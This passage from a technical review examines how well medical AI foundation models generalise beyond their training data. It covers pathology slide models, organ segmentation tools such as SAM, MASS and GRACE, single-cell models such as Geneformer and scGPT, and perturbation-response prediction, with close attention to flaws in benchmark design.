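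"Rare" here means that few people get the disease, not that it was absent from the model's training data. Even if the detector's labelled cases included no example of a cancer, an archive of that size from a cancer hospital very probably contains every organ in the test and unlabelled slides of most of the rare tumours. The rare-cancer score is therefore good evidence that a detector can work with few labels for a tumour, but weak evidence of how it would perform on tissue missing from pretraining. The same caution applies to larger successors such as Atlas 2.

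It is unclear whether pretraining on pathology slides is what makes these models transfer. In the second competition of the 2025 MIDOG challenge, software had to tell normal mitotic figures from atypical ones, in which the chromosomes separate wrongly. Entries were scored on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of normal figures and the share of atypical figures classified correctly. The winner adapted DINOv3, a general-purpose image model, and scored 0.908. An entry that adapted Virchow2, Virchow's successor, scored 0.901. An older kind of network that had started from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs, came third with 0.900. The gaps are tiny and the entries differed in many other ways, so the results don't rank pretraining methods, but pretraining on millions of pathology slides gave no visible advantage on the twelve tumour types tested.

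*Going beyond H&E and Oncology* makes a more direct comparison, on tissue much less like what these models usually process. It tests 13 networks that turn slide images into embeddings, some trained on ImageNet and others on pathology slides. The researchers put the same simple classifier on top of each network and trained it to separate subtypes of rheumatoid arthritis and to diagnose Sjögren's disease, in which the immune system attacks the glands that make tears and saliva. The slides also had a different kind of stain, immunohistochemistry, in which antibodies attach a dye to one particular protein to show where it is.

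The pathology models did not significantly outperform the ImageNet models, although the researchers had expected them to. The researchers also found signs that models misread features of autoimmune disease and gave some features too much weight. The lack of a significant difference does not prove that the two groups perform equally, especially if the datasets are small. But a developer who advertises a model's general knowledge of tissue would want it to clearly outperform networks trained on everyday photographs, and these models did not. The disease, tissue and stain all changed together, so the result does not show which of them removed the advantage. The stain is an obvious candidate, because a brown patch on these slides has a meaning that the models could not have learned from H&E slides.

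### Why an unseen organ needs a hint

A cancer detector can classify a slide from any organ, since "cancer" and "no cancer" are possible answers for all of them. But a conventional segmentation network, which outlines organs on a scan, assigns each point to the background or to a structure on a fixed list, such as the liver, spleen or kidneys. It cannot outline the pancreas if the pancreas is not on that list.

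Newer models can be tested on an unseen organ because they accept a prompt indicating what to find. The user types the organ's name, clicks on the organ in the scan, draws a box around it, or supplies another scan in which someone has already outlined it. The model then has to find the matching region. The score therefore depends on both the model and how much information the prompt provides.

In *Robustness Evaluation of a Foundation Segmentation Model Under Simulated Domain Shifts*, Basu (2026) tested the Segment Anything Model (SAM) on the spleen in 41 abdominal CT scans. Although Meta had trained SAM on ordinary photographs and not on spleens, the model reached a mean Dice score of 0.9145. It scored below 0.5, Basu's threshold for a failure, on only 7 of 1,051 slices.

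For every slice, however, SAM received a box drawn exactly around the correct outline, which gave away the spleen's location and extent. The test also left out all slices without any spleen, so it could not show whether SAM would outline a spleen where there was none. On a real scan, finding the right slices and the right region is a large part of the job.

A small calculation gives an idea of what the box is worth. Take the area of the box as 1, and suppose the organ fills a fraction f of it. A program that simply coloured in the whole box would share the area f with the correct outline, so its score would be

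Dice = 2f / (1 + f)

An ellipse fills about 79 per cent of its box, so filling in the whole box would score 0.88 without looking at the image. The spleen is often less regular than an ellipse. If it filled 60 per cent of its box, filling in the box would score 0.75. SAM clearly did better than this, but the box alone could account for a good part of its 0.91.

Basu used the box to study the image model without the uncertainty of a user's prompt, and calls the result an upper bound. She also blurred the images, added noise and changed their contrast, and the mean score moved by less than 0.01 each time. But the box stayed perfect throughout, and a person or program drawing boxes on blurred scans would presumably draw worse ones. The interval around the main score, 0.909 to 0.919, is also too narrow for predicting performance on new patients, because it was calculated as if the 1,051 slices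 were independent, when they come from 41 people.

Even with the box, the model did not match specialist models. Basu cites a Dice score of 0.963 for nnU-Net, a standard method that trains on labelled scans of the organ in question and needs no box. She warns that the conditions are not strictly matched, but SAM had the extra help. Its scores on other targets varied widely. With boxes from the correct answer, SAM scored 0.853 on the liver and 0.837 on kidney tumours in CT. On brain tumours in MRI it scored only 0.515, against 0.874 for the specialist model. On cell nuclei in H&E slides it scored 0.396, and 78 per cent of cases counted as failures. SAM is good at finding clear edges. A spleen on CT has a clear edge almost all the way round, but a brain tumour blends into the swollen tissue beside it, so a high score on the spleen would have been a poor guide to performance on brain tumours.

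### One labelled example instead of a box

An example case gives a model less information than a box drawn around the organ, because it shows the organ in another patient and the model must still find it in the new one. *Learning Generalizable 3D Medical Image Representations from Mask-Guided Self-Supervision* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes MASS, a method that trains a network to do this without human labels. A later version of SAM first divides each scan into hundreds or thousands of unnamed regions. The method then takes one region and makes two copies of the scan, each rotated, rescaled and recoloured differently. The network is given the first copy with the region marked and has to find the same region on the second. After many such exercises, the network can outline the spleen on a new scan when a user gives it one example scan with the spleen outlined.

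With a single labelled scan and no further training, MASS reached a mean Dice score of 0.655 on organs in abdominal CT, 0.621 in abdominal MRI and 0.593 in the head and neck. Its outlines were far too rough for a radiotherapy team to use, but a network trained from scratch on the same single CT scan scored only 0.273. Labelled examples helped more when MASS could also train on them. After training on ten, it scored 0.837 on abdominal CT, matching a network trained on all 23 labelled scans.

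The results for kidney tumours were quite different. MASS scored 0.047 when it was given 60 labelled examples but had not trained on them, and 0.753 after training on them. A likely reason is that a spleen has a usual place and shape, so one person's spleen is a fair guide to another's, whereas seeing a tumour in one patient's left kidney is little help in finding a tumour in the next patient. The results of the organ tests therefore do not carry over to the structures that doctors most need to find.

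Gao and colleagues call the organs "novel structures", but for these scores they had pretrained each model on the whole training set of the same collection, without the organ names or expert outlines. Each model had therefore already trained on regions of those abdomens, and some of those regions will have been spleens and livers. This setting is realistic for a hospital with plenty of unlabelled scans of its own, but it does not test a model on an organ it has never encountered.

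### Taking a whole organ away

*Retrieval-Augmented Correction for Generalist Medical Image Segmentation* (Marcianò, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such a test, although its system, GRACE, solves an easier problem. GRACE corrects an existing outline instead of drawing one from scratch. Another program first drafts the outline, and the user states which organ it is meant to show. GRACE then searches a library of checked cases of that organ for the one with the most similar shape. A correction network combines the draft with the outline from that case and returns a new outline.

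To test GRACE on unfamiliar organs, the researchers left out the liver, the spleen, the pancreas and the outer zone of the prostate in turn. Each time, they removed every case of that organ from both the training data and the library, and retrained the correction network from scratch. They then added checked cases of the missing organ to the library, without further training, and ran GRACE on other patients. Each row below shows the results for one of the four. The corrected score is the draft's score plus the mean gain for the simplest version of GRACE. Another version gave nearly the same results.

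| Checked cases added to the library | Dice score of the draft | Gain from correction | Dice score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 | 0.421 | 0.088 | 0.509 |
| 241 | 0.013 | 0.164 | 0.177 |
| 273 | 0.033 | 0.238 | 0.271 |
| 302 | 0.130 | 0.317 | 0.447 |

We can't tell from these rows whether more cases increase the gain, even though the two seem to rise together. Each row is a different organ with a different starting draft, and nobody tested the same organ with both 50 and 300 cases. The organ with the fewest cases also had the best draft, so it had the least to correct. Marcianò and colleagues list the smallest sufficient number of cases as an open question.

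The correction network improved the outlines of all four organs without having trained on them, but the results were still far from usable. The average score after correction was about 0.35, while a good existing program in the same study scored 0.932 on organs in CT before GRACE corrected its outlines. The drafts in the table were deliberately poor, since they came from a network that the researchers had trained only briefly, on a tenth of the data for each organ. Each organ was therefore new only to the correction network. To add an organ this way, a hospital would need something to draw the first draft and, on this evidence, a hundred or more checked outlines, which would be enough to train an ordinary network instead. Marcianò and colleagues do not claim zero-shot performance on unseen organs.

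Another of their experiments helps explain where the gains come from. They used a corrector trained on livers to repair badly damaged liver outlines. The Dice score rose by 0.512 when the corrector was given a liver from the library as an example, by 0.361 when it was given the outline of a randomly chosen other organ, and by 0.208 with no example. Much of the benefit seems to come from the information that the target is a fairly compact lump, as many organs are. For the pancreas, which is small and varies a lot between people, an example of the wrong organ was slightly worse than none. Success on the liver and spleen therefore gives little reason to expect success on a thin or branching structure, and none of the four held-out organs had such a shape.

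The researchers also withheld whole types of scan from the corrector's training and library. Without MRI, the corrector raised the score for livers on MRI from 0.515 to 0.599, while a version trained with MRI raised it to 0.864. Without ultrasound, it made outlines of the heart on ultrasound worse, lowering the score from 0.438 to 0.236, while a version trained with ultrasound raised it to 0.772. The failing corrector had trained on the same heart chambers in MRI and retrieved the right structure from its library for all 101 test cases. But the retrieved shapes matched poorly, partly because these ultrasound recordings are flat images over time rather than solid volumes. These figures are not directly comparable with those for the unseen organs, where GRACE had fresh examples to draw on, but they show that training on an organ did not ensure the corrector would work on an unfamiliar type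 of scan.

### When the organ in the name does not change

A dataset's name can suggest a change of organ where there is none. MedMNIST, a popular collection of small medical images for testing classifiers, includes three sets called OrganAMNIST, OrganCMNIST and OrganSMNIST. All three show the same eleven organs, taken from the same collection of abdominal CT scans (Yang et al., 2023, *MedMNIST v2*). The letters A, C and S stand for axial, coronal and sagittal, the three directions in which the scans are sliced. Someone who trains a model on the first set and tests it on the third might well report, wrongly, that it generalises to new organs.

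The classifier learns to recognise a liver from below and then has to recognise one from the side. This is a reasonable test of whether it can cope with a change of view, and its score may drop a lot because an organ's outline and neighbours look quite different from another direction. But the possible answers are the same eleven organs in training and testing, so even a model that passed could not name any other organ.

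## How well do single-cell models recognise cell types they were not trained on?

Single-cell models do clearly worse on a cell type when researchers remove it from training. Few studies test this. Most published tests measure how well a model sorts familiar cell types in a new dataset, and simple statistical methods often do that about as well as the large models. Pretraining seems to help most when a researcher has only one or two labelled cells of each type. The models in this section are research tools, not medical devices.

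### Hiding genes

To train a single-cell foundation model, software hides some of a cell's gene measurements, has the model predict them from the rest, and adjusts the model to reduce the error. It repeats this over millions of cells. *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of foundation models in single-cell biology* explains that genes controlled by the same mechanism tend to be active in the same cells, so a model that can predict one from another should have learned something about how they are related.

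Geneformer predicts the missing genes in a ranked list. scGPT, the other widely used model, sorts gene activity into 50 levels and predicts the level of each hidden gene. *Single-Cell Whole-Transcriptome Detection Expands the Observable RNA Space for AI Virtual-Cell Models* points out that ranking loses information, including the absolute amount of each gene's activity and which genes were silent.

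Both models also produce an embedding of the whole cell. Geneformer averages the embeddings of the cell's genes, while scGPT learns a cell embedding directly and uses it to make a second, refined prediction of the hidden genes. If training has worked, cells of the same type should have similar embeddings. Software can then group cells by their embeddings, and a biologist can identify each group from its active genes. Researchers can also train a classifier on labelled cells and use it to label new ones.

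### When the right name is not on the list

Suppose a classifier is trained only on T cells, B cells and monocytes. For each cell, it produces three probabilities that add up to 1 and reports the cell type with the highest. It will therefore label even a megakaryocyte, the bone-marrow cell that makes platelets, as one of those three types. Developers can have it report "unknown" when, for example, the highest probability is below 0.8, but this helps only if the highest probability is low for unfamiliar cells.

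A fair test of a cell-type classifier needs three numbers: the share of familiar cells it names correctly, the share of new cells it calls "unknown", and the share of familiar cells it wrongly calls "unknown". Overall accuracy is not enough. If 50 of 1,000 cells belong to a new type, a classifier with no "unknown" answer can name the other 950 correctly and score 95 per cent while getting every new cell wrong.

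Some researchers build tests with cell types that are missing from the training data. *Feature selection methods affect the performance of scRNA-seq data integration and querying* uses bone marrow data from several sites, and treats one site as the new data and two of its cell types as unseen. *SigPrimedNet*, which describes a classifier for known and unknown cells, includes a melanoma dataset in which malignant cells appear only in the test portion. However, it puts the malignant cells in one "negative" group with fibroblasts and blood-vessel cells, so a correct rejection does not identify a cell as cancer.

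Test sets labelled "out-of-distribution" do not always contain new cell types. The out-of-distribution set in *Improving atlas-scale single-cell annotation models with hierarchical cross-entropy loss* has about 2.6 million cells from 21 studies but no new cell types, because every cell has one of the 164 labels used in training. It is still a good test of how well models handle new studies.

*Leveraging the Cell Ontology to classify unseen cell types* presents OnClass, a method designed to name new cell types instead of just rejecting them. It uses the Cell Ontology, a standard catalogue of cell types and their relationships, to assign names for which it has no labelled cells. Between a mouse dataset and a lemur dataset, where 67 per cent of cell types were unseen, OnClass reached an AUROC of 0.94 on the unseen types. That score is high, but it measures ranking, not how often the top name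 was correct, and OnClass still could not name a type missing from the catalogue. Unseen types are common in practice. In one pair of lemur datasets, 72 per cent of the cell types in the first were absent from the second.

### Geneformer and scGPT without further training

In *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models*, Kedzierska, Crawford and colleagues (2025) tested how well the embeddings of Geneformer and scGPT separate known cell types without further training of either model. They used five human datasets: one from the pancreas, two of blood cells, one of immune cells from several tissues, and Tabula Sapiens, an atlas of many organs.

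They compared the models with three simpler methods. The simplest keeps only the 2,000 genes whose activity varies most between cells. Harmony is a statistical method that aligns matching cells from different batches, and scVI is a much smaller neural network trained on the dataset being analysed.

The main score was the average of three measures. One of these, the silhouette width, compares a cell's average distance to its own type (a) with its average distance to the nearest other type (b):

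s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The researchers rescaled it to run from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means that the types overlap. The other two measures compare computer-made clusters with the experts' labels. One of them, the adjusted Rand index (ARI), is about 0 for random clusters and 1 for a perfect match.

Geneformer and scGPT generally did worse on the average score than all three simpler methods, except on the smaller blood dataset of about 12,000 cells, where scGPT came first. Geneformer also had trouble with batch effects. Its embeddings of the pancreas data grouped cells mainly by experiment, and across the datasets batch explained more of the variation in its embeddings than in the original measurements.

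Harmony and scVI had an advantage, because the researchers ran them on the test datasets and gave them each cell's batch label. Kedzierska and colleagues defend this choice as realistic, since most laboratories can train a small model more easily than fine-tune a large one. The 2,000 variable genes did not have this advantage, because they involve no trained model and no batch labels.

The foundation models had an advantage too. The immune data and Tabula Sapiens were both in scGPT's pretraining data, and part of the pancreas data was in Geneformer's. The test tissues were also similar to those used in pretraining. The test therefore covered familiar kinds of cell and gives little direct evidence about unseen ones. If anything, when a model struggles to separate familiar types, there is less reason to trust it with new ones.

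Kedzierska and colleagues compared an untrained scGPT with versions pretrained on 814,000 kidney cells, 10.3 million blood and bone marrow cells, and 33 million cells from many tissues. All three pretrained versions had a higher median score than the untrained one. But the version trained on many tissues did slightly worse than the one trained on blood and bone marrow, even on datasets that included other tissues.

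The researchers also checked whether the models could do the task they were pretrained on. They hid no genes, so the answers were already in the input. But scGPT's first prediction was close to the average level for every gene, and it had a larger error than simply predicting the average. Its second prediction, which used the cell embedding, was only marginally better. This check may be a little unfair to scGPT, which was trained to fill in hidden genes rather than copy visible ones. Geneformer did better, with a median correlation of 0.56 between predicted and true rankings and a maximum of 0.95.

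### Taking cell types out of training

Nadig, Thoutam and colleagues (2025) tested unseen types much more directly in *Consequences of training data composition for deep learning models in single-cell biology*, a preprint from a team that included Microsoft researchers. They studied blood formation, in which bone marrow stem cells develop through intermediate stages into mature blood cells. Their main model, a small network related to scVI, compresses each cell's gene activity into a few numbers and then rebuilds it from them. They scored the result with R², the squared correlation between real and rebuilt activity, which runs from 0 to 1.

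A model trained on about 100,000 healthy blood cells scored 0.69 on other blood cells, 0.38 on bone marrow, 0.33 on acute myeloid leukaemia (a blood cancer), 0.24 on a skin cancer, and 0 on neurons. A model trained on bone marrow scored 0.62 on bone marrow, so the blood model scored much lower there because it had not seen those cells.

The test sets came from different studies, so batch effects may explain part of the decline. Nadig and colleagues therefore also trained one model on the blood collection without its monocytes and another without its B cells. Each model rebuilt the missing cell type less accurately than a model trained on all the blood cells. The largest errors were in the small number of genes that matter most for recognising the cell type. For example, the model trained without monocytes did badly on FTL, a gene that is especially active in monocytes.

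*XChrom* reports a similar pattern in a different kind of data, a record of which stretches of DNA are open for use in each cell. The researchers kept the size of the training set fixed and raised the share of B cells in it from 0 to 7.3 per cent. Predictions for B cells improved steadily, while those for other cells hardly changed.

Nadig and colleagues found that adding a collection of blood cancers to the healthy blood cells used for training did not significantly improve performance on either leukaemia or skin cancer. They then trained models on bone marrow plus three of four blood-cancer datasets, and tested each model on the fourth. The gains were modest except for multiple myeloma, where R² rose by 17 per cent. But the rest of the cancer collection also contained myeloma cells, so the one clear gain was on a cancer the model had already seen.

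The researchers suggest that malignant cells vary in largely the same ways as healthy ones, for instance in how fast they divide. In support of this, the numbers that the healthy-only models used to summarise a cell could predict most of the variation in the corresponding numbers from the cancer-trained models, with an average R² above 0.85.

**Adding stem cells.** Adding an atlas of embryonic stem cells to the blood data did help. Scientists had switched on many different genes in these cells, which is one way to push them towards more specialised types. Although the atlas contains no true neurons, adding it raised R² on neurons from 0 to 0.12, which is still a very poor reconstruction. The model trained on both datasets also did best on heart and kidney cells. The atlas has more active genes than the other training sets, including some involved in connections between neurons, which probably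 explains the gain.

The gain also depended on the model. When Nadig and colleagues trained versions of Geneformer on the same data, the stem-cell atlas brought no comparable improvement on neurons. The version trained on blood alone still did worse on unseen cells, with an average rank correlation of 0.06 on neurons and 0.62 on blood. Adding blood cancers raised the leukaemia score only from 0.87 to 0.91, which was not significant. Training on cells from many tissues, including the brain, helped most with neurons, though this meant neurons were no longer an unseen cell type.

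These scores measure how well a model represents a cell, not whether it can identify the cell's type. A classifier might still identify the type from a rough representation that captured a few distinguishing genes, but the models missed those genes.

### More cells and more models

Developers have mostly tried to improve coverage by collecting more cells. *Evaluating the role of pretraining dataset size and diversity* (2026) tests whether this works. The study pretrained 400 models on data drawn from a collection of 22.2 million cells and ran 6,400 experiments, both zero-shot and with fine-tuning (further training on labelled examples). Performance tended to level off with only a fraction of the cells in current training collections, and there was no clear pattern of more data giving better results.

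By contrast, *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions* reports that a larger and more diverse collection of cells consistently improved Geneformer's predictive potential. The developers expanded their collection to about 104 million cells. The two findings may be compatible, because part of the developers' evidence is pretraining loss, the error on hidden genes, and a model can get better at filling in genes without getting better at telling cell types apart. The choice of cells may also still matter after a plateau, since a few thousand neurons may add a lot even when another million blood cells would add almost nothing.

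In July 2026, Chen, Zahedi and colleagues compared six models under shared rules in *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics*. No model was best on every task. The table gives the best result on each of three single-cell datasets, first for grouping cells zero-shot and then for naming their types after training on labels. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for each cell type, so rare types count as much as common ones.

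| Cells | Number of types | Best ARI, zero-shot | Best accuracy, with labels | Best macro F1, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aorta | 11 | 0.87 (scGPT-spatial) | 0.97 (three models) | 0.95 |
| Dendritic cells from the spleen | 7 | 0.47 (scGPT-spatial) | 0.93 (CellPLM) | 0.88 (CellPLM) |
| Bone marrow | 45 | 0.50 (scELMo) | 0.86 (CellPLM) | 0.73 (CellPLM) |

Most models easily identified the cell types in the aorta, which are broad and distinct, such as muscle cells and immune cells. The best zero-shot score was much lower on the dendritic cells, which are closely related types of immune cell. On bone marrow, scELMo, which builds its gene embeddings from written descriptions of what genes do, scored highest, while GenePT, which also starts from text, scored only 0.12.

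Some large failures did not show up in the accuracy scores. One model, Nicheformer, classified 83 per cent of the dendritic cells correctly, but its macro F1 was 0.43 because it did well on common types and badly on some rare ones.

For these three datasets, Chen and colleagues used 80 per cent of the cells for training and 20 per cent for testing, with the same mix of cell types in both. Every cell type in the test set was therefore also in the training set, so the scores for naming cell types don't measure how well the model recognises unseen types. Chen and colleagues call for tests that leave a whole tissue or disease out of training.

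### The case for fine-tuning and newer models

Developers can reply that zero-shot use was never the main purpose of these models. Both Geneformer and scGPT did well in their original papers after fine-tuning. However, the developers have advertised zero-shot use too. Geneformer's developer said in an interview for *Current opinions on large cellular models* that the model had consistently improved predictions, both zero-shot and with fine-tuning on limited data. Rosenfield and colleagues add that a better score after fine-tuning can be a statistical artefact and need not mean that pretraining taught the model any biology.

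In a January 2026 preprint, *A unified framework enables accessible deployment and comprehensive benchmarking*, Hou, Yang and colleagues tested 13 models. Their results let us check both this reply and the hope that newer models do better. Six of their datasets came out after October 2025, when every model had already been trained or published, so those cells are unlikely to have been in the pretraining data. The main baseline was principal component analysis (PCA), a long-established method that here compressed the 2,000 most variable genes into 50 numbers.

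PCA came second overall in zero-shot grouping across 13 datasets, behind only SCimilarity, a large but fairly plain network that does not use the transformer design of Geneformer and scGPT. On stomach cells of 20 types, SCimilarity had an adjusted Rand index (ARI) of 0.68, PCA 0.65, and the best of the other models about 0.57.

Fine-tuning raised scores, and most models then identified at least 98 per cent of cells correctly. A classifier built on PCA also reached that level and again ranked second overall, so the large models offered little extra for familiar cell types with plenty of labels.

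Pretrained models did better when very few labelled cells were available. Hou and colleagues picked five cell types from a new dataset and supplied one labelled cell of each. Matching other cells to these examples by raw gene activity gave an average accuracy of 0.54, compared with 0.20 for guessing. Five of the 13 models, including scGPT, consistently did better than raw gene activity in these few-label tests. With five labelled cells of each type, raw gene activity alone reached 0.88, so most of the advantage of pretraining had gone.

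Even so, fine-tuning cannot teach a model to recognise an unseen cell type, because by definition nobody has labelled examples of it. A good pretrained model may help to find other cells of that type once a biologist has identified one, but someone or something has to notice that first cell.

It is also hard to know which model to choose. *Evaluating the Utilities of Foundation Models in Single‐Cell Data Analysis* ranks CellFM among the top three of eleven models for performance and ease of use combined. In Hou and colleagues' tests, CellFM was among the weakest, reaching only 81 per cent after fine-tuning. The two comparisons used different tasks and criteria, but a laboratory relying on the first could reasonably have chosen a model that did poorly in the second.

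### Finding malignant cells in a patient's sample

Single-cell models could plausibly be used to look for leukaemia cells that remain after treatment. A laboratory would sequence thousands of cells from the patient's bone marrow, and the model would mark the malignant ones. Malignant cells are difficult for the models that Kedzierska and colleagues tested, because the developers left these cells out of the pretraining data for both Geneformer and the largest scGPT model.

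An accuracy of 98 per cent would be far too low when malignant cells are rare. In a sample of 10,000 cells of which 10 are malignant, a model that wrongly marks 1 per cent of the healthy cells raises about 100 false alarms, so at most one in eleven marked cells is malignant. A model that called every cell healthy would be 99.9 per cent accurate but would miss every malignant cell. A relevant test would exclude whole patients and at least one type of leukaemia from training, then report how many malignant cells the model found and how many false alarms it raised in each patient. It would also compare the model with methods that laboratories already use to find malignant cells, such as flow cytometry, which identifies cells by their surface proteins.

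Nadig and colleagues' results on malignant cells are a reason for caution. If the features of healthy cells can describe much of a leukaemia cell, a model may reconstruct that cell fairly well but still place it among healthy cells and so miss the cancer.

Some studies use tasks closer to medical decisions. *Empirical Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Models for Predicting Cancer Outcomes* compares Geneformer and scGPT with variable genes, PCA and scVI on cancer stage, response to treatment, tissue of origin and breast cancer subtype. The subtype task has only two answers, oestrogen-receptor-positive and triple-negative. A model limited to those answers would misclassify a patient whose cancer lacks the oestrogen receptor but carries large amounts of another protein, HER2, because that cancer belongs to neither group.

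## Can models predict how an untested cell line will respond to a drug or gene change?

Models can predict part of an untested cell line's response, mostly the part it shares with lines already tested. Averaging the measured responses of those tested lines captures much of the same part, and few models clearly do better. Predicting how a particular line will differ from that average is still hard. The models are research tools for choosing experiments, not medical devices.

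A cell line is a population of cells, often from a tumour, that laboratories can keep growing. Most of the evidence concerns gene knockdowns, in which CRISPR interference (CRISPRi) turns down the activity of one chosen gene. In a typical test, the model receives the name of a gene or drug and measurements of untreated cells from the new line, called control cells. It must then predict how the activity of thousands of genes will change. Sequencing destroys a cell, so researchers can't measure the same cell before and after treatment. They instead compare the average treated cell with the average control cell.

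### The part that lines share

Write δ(p,c) for the change that perturbation p causes in cell line c, with one number for each gene. It has two parts:

δ(p,c) = s(p) + u(p,c)

Here s(p) is the change that all lines share, and u(p,c) is the part specific to line c. Every line has to make proteins, so knocking down a gene needed for that will disturb most lines in a similar way, and s(p) is large. A drug that blocks a receptor acts mainly on lines that carry the receptor, so more of its effect is in u(p,c).

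The simplest prediction for an untested cell line is the average response of the tested lines to the same drug or gene change. This prediction is called a mean baseline. It works because differences between lines partly cancel out in the average, while the shared part of the response remains.

Some invented numbers show how well it can do. Suppose that the responses of any two lines correlate at 0.55, where 1 means that all genes change in the same proportions and 0 means no relation. Rescale each response so that its variance across genes is 1. The shared part then has a variance of 0.55 and the peculiar part 0.45. An average of n lines has a variance of 0.55 + 0.45/n, and only the shared part links it to the new line, so its correlation with the new line's response is

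r = 0.55 / √(0.55 + 0.45/n)

The baseline's r is 0.55 with one other line and 0.68 with four, and it would reach only √0.55, or 0.74, with an unlimited number. The baseline uses no information about the new line, not even its control cells. To exceed 0.74, a model has to predict some of u(p,c).

The baseline also does well on squared error. On a scale where predicting no change has an error of 1, copying one other line has an error of 0.90 and averaging four lines has an error of 0.56. No prediction that ignores the new line can have a lower expected error than the true average. A model trained to reduce squared error will therefore move towards predicting the average whenever it cannot predict how a line differs from it.

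A cruder mean baseline averages over perturbations instead of cell lines. It predicts that knocking down an untested gene will have the same effect as the average knockdown. This often scores well too, because many knockdowns stress cells or slow their growth. Much of the published argument is about this cruder baseline, but for an untested cell line, the average effect of the same knockdown in other lines is usually harder to beat.

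### Leaving out K562

Piao, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Learning Adaptive Perturbation-Conditioned Contexts for Robust Transcriptional Response Prediction*. Their model, ADAPERT, uses a network of known protein interactions to pick out the genes most likely to react to a knockdown. They trained it and nine other models on RPE1 (retina), HepG2 (liver) and Jurkat (T cells), then tested them on K562, a leukaemia line. One of the nine was State, the first model of this kind from the Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation.

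The discrimination score in the table measures whether a prediction is closer to the measured response for the correct knockdown than to those for other knockdowns. Guessing gives a score of 0.5. The overlap is the share of the 50 most affected genes that a method identified.

| Method | Correlation | Discrimination | Overlap, top 50 genes | Mean absolute error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
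| Same knockdown, averaged over the other three lines | 0.650 | 0.909 | 0.348 | 0.065 |
| Linear model using written gene descriptions | 0.515 | 0.595 | 0.171 | 0.036 |
| ADAPERT | 0.460 | 0.692 | 0.167 | 0.035 |
| TxPert | 0.405 | 0.622 | 0.170 | 0.036 |
| State | 0.309 | 0.698 | 0.058 | 0.040 |
| scGPT | 0.078 | 0.502 | 0.012 | 0.055 |

The average of the other cell lines ranked first on every measure in the table except mean absolute error, where it ranked second worst. Doubling every predicted change would leave the correlation the same, so a method can score well on correlation even if its predicted changes are much too large or too small. The average seems to have predicted the pattern of changes well but not their size. That may be enough for a researcher who wants to know which genes to look at, but not for one who wants to know how strongly a treatment acts.

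The formula above gives 0.66 for three lines, close to the 0.650 in the table, although the match may be luck. Results also vary a lot between knockdowns. For 59 per cent of them, the average of the other lines reached a correlation of at least 0.7.

Piao and colleagues trained the rival models themselves, and State might have done better if its developers had trained it. But that cannot explain why ADAPERT also fell short of the average. Piao and colleagues had designed ADAPERT for new genes in a familiar cell line, and it did much better there. On K562 knockdowns absent from training, it reached 0.620, compared with 0.387 for the cruder mean baseline.

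The models did a little better in a more recent comparison. Bendidi, Kenyon-Dean and colleagues (2026), in *OCCAM*, trained five models on the same three lines and applied them to K562 and to H1, a line of human embryonic stem cells. Copying the measured effect from other lines again gave a higher correlation than any of the models. But their own model, OCCAM, was better than copying at telling knockdowns apart, with discrimination scores of 0.749 on K562 and 0.644 on H1, against 0.709 and 0.569. On H1, where the data came from a different laboratory method, all five models had errors at least ten times as large as those from predicting no change.

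Bendidi and colleagues also checked how reproducible the measurements were. They split the cells for each knockdown into two halves and used one as the correct answer. In HepG2, the other half correlated with it at only 0.37. OCCAM reached 0.40, but in an easier test where it had trained on HepG2 and on the same knockdowns in other lines. With data this noisy, about 0.4 may be the best correlation one can expect, and a model that smooths out noise can beat a repeat measurement.

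### Poor models or poor scores?

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) made the case against deep learning for this task widely known. The paper compared five foundation models and two other deep learning models with deliberately simple methods, and none of the seven did better. For genes that were not perturbed in the training data, the deep learning models did no better than predicting the average of the training perturbations.

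Two groups of critics then argued that the usual scores were at fault, but drew different conclusions. Viñas Torné and colleagues developed Systema, a framework for scoring these predictions. They found that systematic differences between perturbed and control cells inflate the correlation, according to slides from the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL, 2025). If every knockdown stresses the cells, a model can score well by predicting stress each time. Palla explains in *Virtual Cell Perturbation Metrics Reloaded* that Systema therefore measures changes from the average perturbed cell instead of from control cells. This removes the effects that all the perturbations share.

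Piao and colleagues scored their models on new genes in RPE1 cells, with and without the effects common to most knockdowns. Removing those effects lowered State's correlation from 0.583 to −0.044, so nearly all of its apparent success came from them. ADAPERT's fell from 0.667 to 0.379.

However, Systema does not fully solve the problem for a new line. In the K562 test, a linear model that received only an arbitrary label for each gene scored 0.695 with the new reference, but it matched predictions to knockdowns only at chance level (0.503). A likely reason is that the reference came from the other three lines. Any difference between K562 and those lines would then count as a correctly predicted change, and a model can get that difference from the control cells.

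The other critics defended the models. In *Diversity by Design*, Mejia, Miller and colleagues (2025) used simulations and two real datasets to argue that common scores reward a model for predicting the average when few genes respond or the control cells are unrepresentative. A later paper by much the same group, *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, responds directly to the negative findings and attributes them largely to the metrics rather than the models.

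An example with invented numbers illustrates their point. Suppose a knockdown changes 20 genes out of 1,000, each by 1 unit. A model that predicts no change has a mean squared error of 20/1,000, or 0.02. A second model identifies all 20 genes and predicts half the true change, but is off by 0.2 on each of the other 980. Its error is 0.044, more than twice as large, although a biologist would find this model far more useful. If only the 20 affected genes are counted, the first model's error is 1 and the second's is 0.25.

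The proposed remedy is to give more weight to genes that really respond and to check each metric against two controls. The negative control is the mean baseline, and the positive control is a fresh sample of measured cells with the same perturbation, which scores about as well as any prediction could. A metric that gives both controls similar scores cannot show whether a model predicts well.

This is a sound test of a metric, and a model's poor result on a metric that fails it should count for little. But weighting relies on responsive genes that can be chosen only after the experiment, and a score that mostly ignores the other 980 genes does little to penalize a model for wrongly predicting changes in them. ADAPERT's results on new genes suggest that some newer models beat the crude mean baseline, even on the ordinary correlation. In the same test, though, Geneformer only matched that baseline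 and scGPT did far worse, so flawed metrics do not fully explain the findings of Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues.

### How unfamiliar is the new line?

A cell line left out of training can still closely resemble one that was included. *VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters, using data on 170 cancer cell lines treated with three drugs and on T cells from eight blood donors treated with interferon beta, an immune signal. The researchers held out lines or donors at random in one version of the test, and in the other chose those whose control cells looked least like the ones in training.

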